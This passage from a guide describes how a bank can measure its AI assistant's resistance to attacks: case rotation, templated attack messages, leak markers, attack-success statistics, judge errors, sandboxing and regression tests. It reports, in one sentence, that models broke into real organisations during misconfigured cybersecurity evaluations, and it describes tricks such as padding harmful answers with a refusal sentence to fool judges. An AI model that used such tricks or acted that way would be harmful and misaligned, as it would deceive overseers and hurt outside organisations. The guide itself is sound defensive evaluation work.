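Another precaution is to choose the weighting of the results at random. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which an evaluator announces two possible weightings and picks one at random. People who don't know which weighting will count have to spread their effort over several goals. The bank could announce that the next score will give extra weight to either disclosure or tool calls, and draw lots after the developers finish their work. In the model, this can beat any fully open scheme if the people under evaluation dislike risk and know better than the evaluator which goals are easier for them, though real developers may just be annoyed by it.

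### Rotation and templates

Truong and colleagues argue that hiding a test once is not enough, and recommend replacing cases, generating new ones and limiting repeated exposure. The data company Scale AI excludes models from SEAL, its set of private leaderboards, if they may have been exposed to the prompts through an API. The bank can't exclude the model it serves, so it has to replace cases.

Replacing attacks quickly makes scores harder to compare over time. If the bank replaces 40 of its 200 attacks at a time, oldest first, consecutive versions of the suite share 160 attacks. After four rounds, 40 of the original attacks remain. The bank can keep retired attacks for checking old fixes, but it should leave them out of the main score.

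Templates make replacements quicker to write. A template fixes how the attack works and leaves gaps for details such as the caller's role, the pretext and the format. Five roles, eight pretexts and six formats give 240 different messages. The bank can use them for new held-out cases and replacements, while the regression set stays fixed between versions.

But anyone who reads a dozen of these messages can probably guess the template, and a developer could then write a filter for every message that fits it. The messages also differ in strength, so drawing a new set can change the score even if the assistant hasn't changed.

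### Finding out whether a case has leaked

A marker string is a random sequence of characters added to a document to make copies recognisable. The bank can search the web for it, or give a new model the first half and see whether it supplies the rest. If each contractor's copy has a different marker, a leaked file also shows whose copy it came from.

Someone can delete a marker, and a model may have trained on a marked document without being able to repeat the string. A marker in the file also doesn't protect the attack text that the harness sends to the provider, and adding random characters to the attack might make the test recognisable to the model. Customer B's invented address is a better marker for that text, because it already belongs in the test data. If a new model can complete the address without seeing the test database, the bank should suspect a leak.

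The bank can also write fresh cases and compare them with old ones, as in the Codeforces example, but the fresh cases may be stronger attacks. The fallback snapshot helps because its weights can't have learned from any of the cases if the bank downloaded it before writing them. The invented results below show how the comparison works.

| System | Old attacks that succeed | Fresh attacks that succeed |
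|---|---|---|
| Fallback snapshot with the bank's original prompt and guardrails | 12% | 13% |
| Hosted assistant as customers use it | 2% | 9% |
| Hosted model with the bank's original prompt and guardrails | 10% | 11% |

The two sets are about equally strong against the snapshot, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap in the hosted assistant. The gap almost disappears when the bank removes its own later fixes, which points to overfitting by the bank's developers. If the gap had remained, the bank would have had reason to suspect the provider's model or filters.

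### The case against secrecy

Secrecy has drawbacks, and an organisation doesn't have to hide everything about a test. Truong and colleagues compare five tests and separate a test's content (the questions, answers and exact scoring) from its design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does).

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college entrance exam | Private | Public |
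| NIST's face recognition tests | Private | Partly public |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Private | Mostly private |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users all the time | Largely public |
| HELM, Stanford's language model benchmark | Almost all public | Public |

They recommend keeping content private and design public. Their categories are a little loose, since they rate Chatbot Arena's content as fairly private but also say it releases its prompts. The steady arrival of new prompts protects Chatbot Arena, much as rotation would protect the bank.

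The main objection to private content is that outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether the attacks were any good. Mistakes can also survive for years. If the scoring program contains a misspelt version of B's address, it may miss every real disclosure, and no outside reader will point this out. Someone could also weaken the suite deliberately. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, warn that benchmarks for legal AI can be captured or watered down. At the bank, a manager whose bonus depends on the score could quietly remove the hardest cases.

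Some people therefore want tests to be fully public, and would keep adding new questions to deal with contamination. That makes sense for a research benchmark that many groups use and can extend, but much less so for the bank, because its attackers would read the new questions too and few outsiders need to reproduce its score.

An outside auditor can catch many of the errors without publication. If 20 of the 200 attacks are faulty, an auditor who examines 30 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. The bank can also give the auditor the suite's hash before each full run, so nobody can drop awkward cases afterwards without the auditor noticing.

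The auditor should not also sell training data or guardrails to the companies involved. Truong and colleagues see this conflict of interest at Scale AI, which supplies training data and ranks models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, which would give outsiders some assurance without showing them the tests.

One objection is that evaluators lose useful help when they hide their methods from developers. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information instead. The bank can ask its provider which kinds of attack the model handles badly, and then write its own test cases.

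Finally, the bank can publish its definitions of failure, the number of cases in each part of the grid, the number of attempts and the results. Readers still wouldn't know whether a 4% attack success rate reflects a strong assistant or weak attacks. The bank could therefore also run the suite on a well-known open-weight model, on its own servers and without guardrails, and publish that score. If the same attacks succeed 45% of the time there, the 4% is stronger evidence of a strong assistant, although readers would still have to rely on the auditor to confirm that the attacks resemble what the bank's customers might try.

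## Running the attacks and scoring the answers

Once the suite is frozen, the bank can start a full run. The suite has 200 attacks and 100 matched benign cases, so running each case ten times produces 3,000 conversations with the hosted assistant and another 3,000 with the fallback.

### One full run

1. The harness builds the manifest and stops if a field differs from what the testers expected, for instance because somebody edited the system prompt that morning.
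2. It checks its own scoring on a few invented transcripts, one of which contains customer B's address. The run goes ahead only if the harness flags the right ones.
3. It shuffles the conversations. If it ran one attack family at a time, a bad half-hour at the provider might affect only the Polish cases.
4. For each conversation it resets the test database, opens a new session and sends the messages along the production path with the production sampling settings.
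5. It stores the exact text that reached the model, the answer before and after the guardrails, every tool call with its arguments and result, the request ID and any error.
6. It scores the stored transcripts, computes the rates and builds the manifest again.

The harness should finish all ten repeats even if the first one succeeds. If it stopped there, a case that works half the time could look the same as one that always works.

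Failed requests should be counted separately from refusals. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a testing feature that marks any HTTP error as a refusal. Suppose the bank's attacks succeed 8% of the time, but 400 of the 2,000 attempts fail because the provider is overloaded. The other 1,600 produce about 128 successes, so counting the errors as refusals lowers the measured rate to 6.4%. The harness should resend those 400 requests, but not any request that a safety filter blocked, even if the block arrives as an error, because the block is a real result.

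Complete transcripts also help explain odd differences later. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same test case can reach the model as different text on different days. The toolkit presented in *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores every token (numbered piece of text) that enters the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without very detailed logs they often couldn't repair a misleading attack success rate (ASR) afterwards, and they had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough.

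### What the open tools supply

The bank doesn't have to write all of this software itself. Five open tools cover much of it:

| Tool | What it supplies | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Multi-turn conversations, tool use, isolated environments, scoring, logs and retries | A connection to its assistant, its own cases and its scoring rules |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Attack techniques, ways to rewrite prompts, connections to targets, and scorers | A fixed regression set, benign cases and checks on its tool log |
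| garak | Ready-made attacks and detectors that score the answers | Benign cases, its own forbidden outcomes and a connection to its assistant |
| promptfoo | A configuration file that lists prompts, targets and checks, plus generated attacks | Its own cases, test accounts and checks on its tool log |
| AdversariaLLM | 12 attack methods, a companion package with 13 judges, tests for over-refusal, and records of computing cost | Support for attacks on hosted models and for guardrails outside the model |

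Inspect is probably the best base for the bank's fixed suite, because conversations, tools and logs are ordinary parts of an Inspect test. The UK AI Security Institute lists support for more than 20 model providers as well as locally run models, so the same test code could cover both of the bank's models. Inspect's 200-plus ready-made evaluations are less useful here because none of them includes customer B.

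PyRIT and garak are better for finding new attacks, which the bank can then turn into fixed cases. In November 2025, Microsoft announced improvements to its hosted testing agent, which is built on PyRIT and can use more than 20 attack strategies.

The default settings of Red Hat's feature need checking against the bank's threat model. Red Hat builds the feature on garak and offers it only as a preview, which it doesn't recommend for production. One of the feature's strategies replaces the system prompt with hostile instructions, which the bank's customers can't do. The feature also tries each new strategy only on prompts where the earlier ones failed, so the later strategies' success rates come from the hardest prompts. Users can define their own kinds of harm, and Red Hat's example for an invented bank includes investment advice.

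Tools change too, so their versions belong in the manifest. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, PyRIT 1.0.0 appeared on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 six weeks later. Inspect's release notes list a change on 28 October 2026 to how the tool reads files from Docker containers. A later release stopped Inspect's scoring command from importing a scorer file named in a log. Importing that file could presumably have let a stranger's log run code on a tester's machine.

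### Attack success rates for one attempt and for several

Suppose the suite has *n* attacks, each attempted *m* times, and attack *i* succeeds *sᵢ* times. An attempt is one whole conversation, however many messages it contains. The one-attempt ASR is the average of *sᵢ*/*m* over all *n* attacks.

The *k*-attempt ASR is the share of attacks that succeed at least once in *k* attempts. If attack *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. The *k*-attempt ASR is the average of these chances across all attacks.

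The same one-attempt attack success rate (ASR) can lead to very different results over many attempts. If every attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt, about 40% of attacks will succeed at least once in 25 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵). But if 2% of attacks always succeed and the rest never do, the share that succeeds stays at 2% however often the attacker tries.

Real suites usually fall in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation by drawing each attack's success probability from a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is the product of (*β* + *j*)/(*α* + *β* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 4.9, the average success probability is again 2%, but most attacks almost never succeed and a few succeed much more often.

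| Pattern of success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 40% |
| Success probability varies, as in the Beta example | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| 2% of attacks always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The bank has to report both the one-attempt rate and the *k*-attempt rate because neither can be calculated from the other. The first describes a typical attempt, while the second is closer to what a persistent fraudster achieves. How the successes are spread across attacks also affects the repair. In the bank's 2,000 attempts, a 2% rate means about 40 successes. If four attacks account for all 40, developers can reproduce and study those four. If the successes are scattered over 37 attacks, there may be no particular wording to fix, and tighter tool permissions would probably help more.

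*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of attacks that succeed on every attempt. That share would be 2% in the last row of the table and nearly zero in the first.

The bank can calculate the rate for up to ten attempts directly from its ten repeats. If an attack succeeded twice, a random selection of five repeats would miss both successes 22% of the time, so its estimated five-attempt rate is 78%. Estimating the rate for more than ten attempts requires an assumption about the attacks that never succeeded. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 72% of the time.

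The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-copies of a prompt, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves. The formula shouldn't be applied to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

Confusing the two levels has misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The study collected 392 answers per request with the new method and counted a success if its scoring found at least one of them harmful, but it collected only one answer per request with the older method. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time.

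They also varied the sampling temperature on Llama 2, an older open-weight model. The attack success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and repeated attempts made at least one success more likely. A test at temperature zero could therefore miss much of the risk to a bank whose production model runs at 0.8.

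Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent the smallest Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, a model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 200 would flag at least one answer in 39% of sets of 100 safe answers.

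### Exact checks and model judges

A program should score every outcome it can check exactly. For 150 of the bank's 200 attacks, it can search the answer and the tool log, as in the branch-manager case. The search should ignore spaces, line breaks and capitalisation, so a reformatted address still counts as a match.

The other 50 attacks are attempts to get investment advice, and they produce 500 answers per run. The simplest way to score these answers, counting every one without a refusal phrase as a success, can greatly overstate how often attacks work. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by this method, but 2.7% of the time according to a model judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated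 the request back into English.

A model judge needs the bank's written definition of investment advice and its borderline examples. Red Hat has its judge choose between "complied", "rejected", "alternative" and "other", which is more informative than pass or fail. A suggestion to speak to a qualified adviser counts as an "alternative", which is the response the bank wants.

The judge should not be the same model as the bank's output guardrail, because it would miss whatever the guardrail misses. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a system which blocks every answer its judge would flag gets a perfect score by definition.

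### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5% | 97.4% |
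| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current large model would probably do better. But almost any system would look safe with Qwen2.5-3B as judge, and the differences between judges are so large that nobody should use one without checking it on their own data.

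Gao also put a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged. This changed the general-purpose models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases and misled a human annotator twice. The bank's assistant could easily produce such an answer without an attacker planning it: "I can't give investment advice, but most people your age would move this into an index fund." The bank should include several answers like this when it checks its judge.

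Judges do worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers to adversarial attacks and found that four specialised judges performed close to chance. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers but was right on only 45% of one group of answers in this study.

Much of this gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the answers. They labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, and then balanced harmful and harmless answers for the comparison. The bank's 500 answers will include many plain refusals, so its judge should do better overall but may do no better on the answers that matter most.

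Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. If the bank wants a second opinion on a doubtful answer, it should ask a person.

### Correcting the rate for judge errors

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the measured rate. Besides the judge's sensitivity, it needs the specificity, which is the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly passes. The observed rate combines real successes with false alarms:

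observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 40 of the 500 investment-advice answers, an observed rate of 8%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate is 0.05/0.87, or about 5.7%. That would mean about 29 answers really gave advice, and the judge flagged 26 of them and missed 3. The other 14 flags were false alarms.

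These error rates are plausible for a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction for GPT-5.4, which had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 when deciding whether pairs of scientific review comments were similar. That task involved no attackers, so the bank's judge could well do worse.

The correction matters more as the assistant gets safer. If the true rate fell by half, from 5.7% to 2.9%, the observed rate would fall only from 8.0% to 5.5%, because the false alarms would remain. Even a perfect assistant would have an observed rate of about 3%. If the observed rate drops below 3%, the formula gives a negative number, and the bank can say only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

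Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. In the example, this gives 5.2%, which excludes the false alarms but also leaves out the missed cases. Precision also depends on the true rate, so the bank couldn't reuse it for the next run. With the same judge, it would be 65% in the first run and 47% after the true rate halved.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers labelled by people, and how uncertainty in both affects the result. Specificity matters most at low success rates. With a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate in this example would be 3.5%; with 0.99, it would be 7.9%. By the paper's variance formula, the best split of a fixed labelling budget in this example is about nine safe answers for every harmful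 one.

On the first run, the bank can have people label all 500 answers, which takes a little over eight hours at a minute each. The labels would give a good estimate of the judge's specificity but a rough one of its sensitivity, because only about 29 answers would be harmful. The bank can add harmful answers from a deliberately weakened assistant, although those may be easier for the judge to recognise.

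In later runs, a person can read all 40 or so flagged answers, plus a random sample of the rest to learn what the judge misses. Reading every flagged answer prevents serious errors in the *k*-attempt rate. With a specificity of 0.97, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of ten safe answers 26% of the time if its false alarms were independent.

### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of harmful answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is really harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when those rates also depend on which model wrote the answer.

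In one of Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models. The formula's denominator was about 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11, while dividing by the bank's 0.87 multiplies it by 1.15. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

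Now suppose the bank upgrades its hosted model. The true rate stays at 5.7%, but the new model writes in a chattier style, which lowers the judge's specificity to 0.94. The observed rate rises to 10.8%. If the bank corrects it with the old specificity, it gets 9.0% and wrongly concludes that the upgrade made the assistant much less safe. The bank therefore has to label a new sample whenever it changes the model, and it needs separate error rates for the fallback.

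### Keeping the judge fixed

The judge is also a model, so updating it can change the score even if the assistant stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues used a published judge's instructions with a different underlying model, and they warn that the original accuracy checks therefore don't show that their version is accurate. The bank should use the same judge model version, instructions, sampling settings and threshold for flagging an answer in every run, and record them with the results.

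An open-weight judge on the bank's own servers is the easiest to keep fixed. If the bank uses a hosted judge, it should choose a pinned model ID and plan for that model's retirement. Before switching judges, it can have both score the same stored answers. If the old judge flags 40 of the 500 answers and the new one flags 55, the difference comes from the judges, because the answers are identical. The bank should then score its previous run with the new judge so that the next comparison uses only one judge. It also needs new human labels for the new judge, though people can reuse their verdicts on the stored answers.

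### Containment and permission to test

A test can do damage if it uses live tools or data. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The bank's assistant has far less freedom than those models, but its testers could make the same kind of mistake. For example, they might connect the account lookup to the test database but forget that the assistant can also open support tickets. A full run could then send hundreds of invented complaints to real staff.

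The test copy needs fictitious customers and its own passwords and keys, which give no access to production systems. Its network should block every outgoing connection except those to the model provider and any hosted judge. Mock tools can replace any that would send an email or move money. Before the first run, someone should try to reach a real system from inside the test copy and confirm that the attempt fails.

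The sandboxes that come with tools such as Inspect confine only the code that the model runs inside them. The bank's account lookup runs in the bank's own application, so a sandbox wouldn't stop it from reaching the real database.

Isolation makes the test copy a little different from production, and the bank should list those differences in the manifest. The prompts, guardrails, tool descriptions and permission rules should be the same in both. If a mock lookup returns B's data when the real one would refuse, the bank will measure a leak that can't happen in production, and if the mock refuses when the real one would return the data, the bank will miss a real leak.

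The bank also needs the model provider's permission for the test. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because sending them harmful queries to judge often led to account suspensions. If the provider suspended the account that also serves the website, the bank's customers would lose their assistant.

Before the first run, the bank should read the provider's terms and ask for written permission that names the test account, the dates, the expected number of requests and the general kinds of attack. It should use a separate account or project for testing and ask whether a suspension there could affect production. If the judge is hosted, its provider has to agree as well. If the provider refuses, the bank shouldn't spread the attacks over several accounts to avoid notice. It can still test the fallback model on its own servers and look for a hosted provider that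 allows such tests.

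## Telling a regression from noise

Suppose the bank's attack success rate (ASR) was 5.0% in the last full run and is 6.8% today. The rise may be a regression, meaning the assistant has become easier to attack, or it may be chance. To tell which, the bank has to know how much the rate varies from run to run when nothing has changed.

### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation comes from sampling. For example, if each run tries an attack ten times and the attack works 20% of the time, it will fail every time in 11% of runs and succeed at least four times in 12%.

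Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance alone changes whether a model refuses. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests got different verdicts across the five seeds, depending on the model. Borderline requests varied most. In one model examined more closely, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The bank should therefore expect its investment-advice cases to vary more than blunt requests for customer B's address.

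At temperature zero the software always picks the likeliest word, yet 4.9% to 12.0% of Larsen's requests still got different verdicts. Some of the differences came from the judge, and others probably came from the rounding errors described earlier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how a server's load changes the order of its additions. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can do a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add up the parts.

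The lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, this change increased the time to process a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* also reports accuracy differences of up to 15% across ten runs of five hosted models with supposedly deterministic settings.

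The bank could make its fallback repeatable, since LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for the inference engine SGLang. Repeatability would help the bank check whether two servers behave identically, but it would be a bad way to measure risk, because ten identical attempts contain no more information than one. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score. When the outcome depends on a single word, an attack that works 30% of the time would never work at temperature zero, and one that works 70% of the time would always work.

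### Testing an unchanged system first

An A/A test compares a system with itself, so any difference it finds is noise. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes one by the software company Verne. On a single day, Verne ran the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 maths problems, with the same prompts, provider and temperature (0.7). A program checked the answers for an exact match, so the grading added no variation.

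Accuracy across the ten runs ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, accuracy differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treated a 3-point drop as a regression would often have raised a false alarm. A test that compared the runs problem by problem flagged none of the 45 pairs.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did something similar for safety, asking 40 configurations of two open-weight models every question twice. On 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number of false alarms expected by chance. A set of 35 harmful requests was much less precise, and the smallest change it could reliably detect ranged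 from 11 to 23 points in the comparisons Kaplan reports.

The bank can learn a lot about its own noise from one full run, because ten attempts at each of 200 attacks amount to ten passes through the suite. Suppose the ASRs of those passes have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 1.4 points. The ASR of a full run should then have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, which is 1.4 divided by the square root of ten.

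This assumes that sampling is the only source of variation. To check, the bank should repeat the full run on a few other days and at different hours. If the results vary much more than expected from the 0.44-point figure, something else is varying, perhaps the server load or the provider's filters. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so the bank should compare fallback runs on the same server where it can.

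### Intervals and the number of cases

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of experiments. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the bank had 400 attacks, tried each once and found an ASR of 5%, the interval would run from 2.9% to 7.1%, or about 2 points either way. With 200 attacks and the same ASR, it would extend about 3 points either way.

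The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. The bank can instead calculate the true success rate, *p*, that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time. For 300 independent cases, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%, so a clean run can't rule out that one attack in a hundred works.

Detecting a change takes more cases, because both rates are uncertain. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For two separate samples tested at the 5% level with 80% power, each run needs about

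*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases. A rise from 5% to 8% requires about 1,060 cases per run. With 200 attacks tried once each, the bank would notice that rise only about 23% of the time.

### Comparing the same cases

The bank sends the same attacks in every run, so it doesn't have to treat the runs as separate samples. Suppose it had 1,000 attacks and tried each once per run:

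| | Succeeds now | Fails now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded last time | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Failed last time | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Treated as separate samples, 5.0% and 6.8% differ by about 1.7 standard errors (a standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate). This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the comparison is inconclusive.

McNemar's test uses only the 42 attacks whose result changed. If the assistant hasn't changed, a changed result is equally likely to go in either direction, so the split should be close to 21 and 21. The observed split of 30 and 12 gives a test statistic of (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12), or about 7.7, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the bank has good evidence of a regression.

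When only a few cases change, the bank should calculate the probability exactly, treating each change as a coin toss. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models gave different verdicts on seven of 100 harmful prompts, and all seven differences went the same way. The chance of seven tosses all landing the same way is 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%. For five tosses it is 6%, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six changed cases to find a significant difference.

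In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that paired tests needed fewer questions than unpaired tests, by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns against correcting for pairing by multiplying the result of a common sample-size calculator, such as G*Power, by one minus the correlation between the runs. This easy mistake gives only half the required number of cases, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

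The ASR can stay the same while many individual results change. For example, if 20 attacks stop working and 20 others start, there are 20 new problems to look at. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore recommends reporting how many individual results changed alongside the overall score. An A/A test shows how many changes to expect from noise alone.

### Repeated attempts and similar cases

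The bank tries each attack ten times, so it can't use the simple form of McNemar's test. Instead, it calculates how much each attack's success rate changed and averages the 200 changes. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √200. If the average change is 1.8 points and the standard deviation is 12 points, the standard error is 0.85 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 points. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent cases. Here, that would mean counting 200 cases as 2,000, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

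How much the repeats help depends on what the bank wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Repeats reduce only the noise in the answers, which is all that matters if the bank wants to know whether the assistant has changed on these 200 attacks. If it wants to know how often attacks of this kind work in general, the noise from the choice of attacks matters too, because another team would have written a different 200.

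The table below assumes that each attack's success probability is drawn from a Beta(0.25, 4.75) distribution, which gives an average ASR of 5%. The last column gives the difference in ASR that two runs of an unchanged assistant would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Design | Attempts per run | 95% interval for attacks of this kind | Gap between unchanged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks, 1 attempt each | 200 | ±3.0 points | 3.9 points |
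| 200 attacks, 10 attempts each | 2,000 | ±1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 200 attacks, 20 attempts each | 4,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 400 attacks, 10 attempts each | 4,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.9 points |

Ten attempts per attack are a big improvement on one. Further repeats still help the bank notice a change on the same attacks, but writing more attacks improves the general estimate more. Wang shows a similar benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

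Similar attacks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the 200 attacks were four variants of each of 50 templates, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, so the suite would be as informative as 80 unrelated attacks. Miller found a bigger effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the groups made the standard error about three times as large.

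A bootstrap handles both repeats and groups. The computer draws 50 templates at random from the 50, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and keeps all the variants and repeats of each. It then calculates the change in ASR for that selection. It repeats the draw and calculation until it has 10,000 results, and the middle 95% of them is the interval. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) also describes a version that uses only one of the repeated answers per draw, for products that call the model only once per input. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such comparisons, so the bank doesn't have to write the code.

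None of these intervals includes the judge's errors unless the bank adds them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such sources of error were 53% to 70% too small in the applications it examined.

### Looking many times

The bank's grid has 15 groups of attacks and five of benign cases. If the bank tested all 20 every week at the 5% level, it would expect 20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52 false alarms a year even if the assistant never changed, and people would soon stop reading the alerts. If the groups were independent, 64% of weeks would have at least one false alarm.

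Looking only at the overall score would avoid this but could miss a real regression in one group. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven kinds of behaviour while the overall score didn't change.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at 0.25%, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 2.6 a year, but the bank needs about 1.9 times as many cases to keep 80% power. Holm's method gives the same weekly protection against false alarms and misses slightly fewer regressions. It sorts the 20 p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It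 is suitable for choosing which groups a tester should look at, but not for automatically blocking a release.

The same problem arises within a single run if someone keeps adding repeats until the result is significant. The bank should fix the number of repeats beforehand. If it needs to check results as they arrive, it can use an anytime-valid test, which stays accurate however often someone looks. Kotawala found that using such a test roughly doubled the threshold a result had to pass.

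Comparing each run only with the previous one also misses slow changes. A rise of 0.4 points per run may never trigger an alarm, even though it takes the ASR from 5% to 9% in ten runs. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, compares every run with the same baseline. The bank plots the ASR of each full run on a chart with a centre line at the baseline average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. With an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.44 points, the limits are about 3.7% and 6.3%. If the results follow a bell curve, about one run in 370 will fall outside the limits when the assistant hasn't changed.

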